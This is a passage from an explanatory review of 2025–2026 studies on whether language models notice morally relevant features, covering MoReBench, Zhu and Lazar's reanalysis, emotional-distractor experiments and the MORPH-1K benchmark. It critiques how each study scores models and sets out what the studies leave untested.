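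The researchers applied the criteria to *thinking traces*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They used 500 of the scenarios, and another language model judged whether each trace met each criterion. The 14 models' scores for identifying considerations ranged from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for the largest Qwen3 model. GPT-5 scored 55.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 52.8%. The average was 52.7%, although the paper's running text gives 46% to 48%. The average for avoiding harmful advice was higher, at 81.1%.

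If the results are taken at face value, these models missed nearly half of what experts thought a good analysis should mention. In a scenario about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients, which is the same mistake as advising the ward manager without considering the person who received the wrong drug.

However, a model may score low on a consideration it did notice. For models such as GPT-5, the available trace is usually a summary, and the developer's software may have dropped the consideration when it shortened the text. Longer traces also have more chances to meet a criterion. The researchers think this may explain why the largest model did not have the best overall score in any of the five model families they compared by size.

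The marking is also strict. To check their criteria, the researchers had experts write analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the cases. Two sets that the experts had written to a high standard averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1 across all types of criteria. A similar score for a model is therefore hardly evidence that it fails to notice morally relevant features.

### Rewriting the marking scheme

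In June, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reanalysed *MoReBench* in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* and blamed much of the models' poor performance on the test. They first argue that the experts and the models did different tasks. The experts listed everything a good analysis should cover, while the models wrote a single analysis.

Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write lists of criteria for 100 of the cases. They then used a language model to check whether each expert point appeared in the corresponding list.

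| Model | Expert points in the model's list | Score for its open-ended analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

This is good evidence that models can produce many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer. Someone building an adviser could therefore have the model write a long list of considerations before it gives any advice.

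The last two rows make the result harder to interpret. Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023, yet its lists covered more expert points than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps the relevant features were easy to notice because whoever wrote the cases had already highlighted them. Or the judge may have been lenient, for example by counting "considers the effects on everyone involved" as covering a point about a particular person.

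Zhu and Lazar also compared the experts' lists with those of 11 models on 100 cases. They counted 5,748 points that only the models had and 2,542 that only the experts had, even though they had chosen cases where the experts seemed to have the most points of their own. But about 80% of the models' surplus came from two categories: practical wisdom or framing, and epistemic humility. These include advice to present the dilemma in a balanced way and to separate facts from assumptions, which is useful but would fit almost any case. On consequences, harms and benefits, the experts had slightly more points of their own (917 against 878).

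Zhu and Lazar's last argument concerns how the criteria are worded. The instructions for *MoReBench* required experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet and that were not tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against this rule and rewrite those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. After 44% of the criteria were changed, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

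Some of the original criteria seem unfair because they combined several demands in one item, or added words such as "honestly" that could make an answer fail even when it made the right point. But a more general criterion can fail to test whether a model noticed the relevant feature. Suppose an expert had written "recognises that the nurse's visa depends on the manager". If this were changed to "considers the consequences for the nurse", an answer could meet it by mentioning embarrassment. The model could then score higher without having noticed the nurse's visa problem.

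The new scores also barely distinguish between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, met 4,013 of the rewritten positive criteria, and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 met 3,956. The reanalysis gives good reason to think the original scores were too low, but it doesn't follow that 89% is correct. Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and accept that a model could still fail when it has to work out for itself what matters.

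### Emotional stories before the question

Another way to test whether models pick out the relevant features is to add something irrelevant and see whether their answers change. Shaw and colleagues (2026) did this with *moral distractors*, short emotional stories that have nothing to do with the case. According to Zhu and Lazar, the distractors could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

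A shift of that size would be alarming in an adviser. The manager might complain about a sick dog before asking about the nurse, and the dog shouldn't affect the patient's right to know what happened. But a changed judgement doesn't show whether the model overlooked the patient or noticed the patient and gave that right less weight.

Models can weigh morally relevant features inconsistently even when nothing distracts from them. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of wrongs and had them choose the worse one. They compared the results for a set of pairs with the results for the same set in reverse order. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the model's ranking of moral principles, or its failure to form a consistent ranking, changed. The models answered without reasoning first, so they might be more consistent if they were allowed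 to reason. Each question stated both wrongs, so a failure to notice them is an unlikely explanation.

### MORPH-1K: the same features with and without noise

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate how well models notice morally relevant features. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, appeared in July and has 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases cover concerns such as harm, fairness, loyalty and authority in four social settings, from personal relationships to how people treat outsiders.

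Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case, both in a clean version and under five kinds of noise. Three kinds used the emotional stories from Shaw and colleagues (ten negative, ten neutral and ten positive). The fourth added irrelevant details to the case, and the fifth put an unrelated chat before it. Two experts checked a sample of 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant.

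To compare two lists, the researchers turned each feature into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and lower for less similar ones. If A is the list from the clean case and B is the list from the noisy one, the score in one direction is

similarity(A, B) = average over each feature a in A of the highest cos(a, b) for any b in B

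The researchers matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other list. They calculated the score in both directions because the lists often differed in length. As a lower baseline, they compared lists from 500 pairs of unrelated cases.

The models' mean similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, well above their floors of 0.57 to 0.69. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but Kilov and colleagues think it mostly affected how finely the model divided them. They also tested a tiny model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, whose scores fell to about the floor or below under several kinds of noise. The measure can therefore detect at least a severe failure.

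### Why stable features may still be the wrong ones

A model can get a high similarity score without identifying the right features. If it leaves the patient out of both the clean and the noisy version of the ward case, the omission doesn't lower its score, because the two lists still match. A model that listed "honesty, fairness and everyone's wellbeing" for every case would get a perfect 1. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also checking the quality of the answers on the clean cases. They rely on earlier studies to claim that models handle clean cases well, but those studies used other cases and mostly older models.

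The average can also hide the loss of an important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features for the clean case, repeats seven of them exactly and loses three, whose closest matches score 0.6 each. The average is (7 × 1 + 3 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.88, which is higher than the mean of any model in the study. In practice, models reword the features they keep, which lowers the score, so a mean of 0.86 doesn't show how many features they lost. If a lost feature was the visa, the advice to the manager could change completely.

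The scores would be easier to interpret with a ceiling as well as a floor. Nemotron 3 Super's mean of 0.80 is less than halfway from its floor of 0.63 to a perfect 1, but 1 is not a realistic ceiling because a model words its answers differently each time. The fairest ceiling would be the score from comparing two sets of answers to the same clean case. If that score were also about 0.80, the noise would seem to have had no effect, but if it were 0.95, the noise would have lowered the score somewhat.

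### Why the studies disagree

The tests don't measure the same thing, so several of their results could be true together.

| Test | What a good result means | What a model could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the public | People preferred the model's features | Features that the judges missed too |
| *MoReBench* | Its reasoning contains the points that experts listed | Relevant points that no expert listed |
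| Listing criteria | It can produce those points when asked for a long list | Using them in its advice |
| Moral distractors | Its judgement stays the same | A feature that it missed from the start |
| MORPH-1K | It lists similar features despite the noise | The same feature in both versions |

Shaw and colleagues' findings may be consistent with MORPH-1K's, because a model's judgement might change while the features it identifies stay the same. For example, a model might list the error, the promise and the patient with or without the story about the dog, but advise disclosure in one case and silence in the other.

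The cases also differ in their moral language. Kilov and colleagues removed it in the 2025 experiment, but for MORPH-1K they used a dictionary of moral vocabulary to reject cases with too few moral words, and favoured those that most clearly expressed a particular moral concern. This made it easier to cover many kinds of concern evenly, but also brought back some of the pre-highlighting. The added noise surrounds the moral words without removing them, so a model that picked out words such as "betrayed" could do well on MORPH-1K and badly on the manager's page about Sam.

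The models may also have improved. The 2025 experiment used models from early 2025 or before, *MoReBench* mostly used models from mid-2025, and MORPH-1K used models from the first half of 2026. No model appears in both of Kilov and colleagues' studies, so better models or easier cases could equally explain the difference in results. Even the newest results don't cover models released since then.

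Finally, Seth Lazar is a co-author of both Kilov studies, the reanalysis of *MoReBench* and the survey of evaluations. His group deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own earlier pessimism. But both of the optimistic results come from that group, and none of these studies independently replicates either one.

### Relationships, history and power

Little of this evidence is specifically about relationships, history or power. Zhu and Lazar's counts come closest. For effects on relationships or trust, the experts made 75 points that a model's list lacked, and the models made 57 that the experts' lists lacked. For role obligations and boundaries, the counts were 176 and 173. These are totals over 11 models, so the same expert point can count up to 11 times. They don't show a large gap in either direction, but they are too small to rule one out. None of the main categories covers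 past events or power.

The cases in Kilov and colleagues' 2025 study are all interpersonal, so relationships matter in most of them. The researchers deliberately avoided legal and institutional questions, which probably removed many cases where power depends on formal rules. People judged each list of features as a whole, so we can't tell from the results whether a model missed a friendship more often than an injury.

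MORPH-1K includes cases about loyalty and authority, and about a quarter are set at work. But its main results compare models and kinds of noise, and don't give separate scores for these cases. The experiments on ties and status described earlier change one of these features at a time, but they test whether a clearly stated fact affects the answer, not whether a model can pick that fact out of a cluttered account.

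None of these studies separately tests whether a model notices an old promise mentioned in passing, or power that nobody has named. Both may be harder to notice than harm. A single word such as "injured" can reveal a harm, but a reader can infer Sam's dependence on the manager only by combining the contract, the visa paperwork and the fact that the writer has to sign. "I told Sam in May not to worry" sounds like small talk until the reader learns what happened on Monday. Researchers who select cases by their moral vocabulary will tend to leave out these situations.
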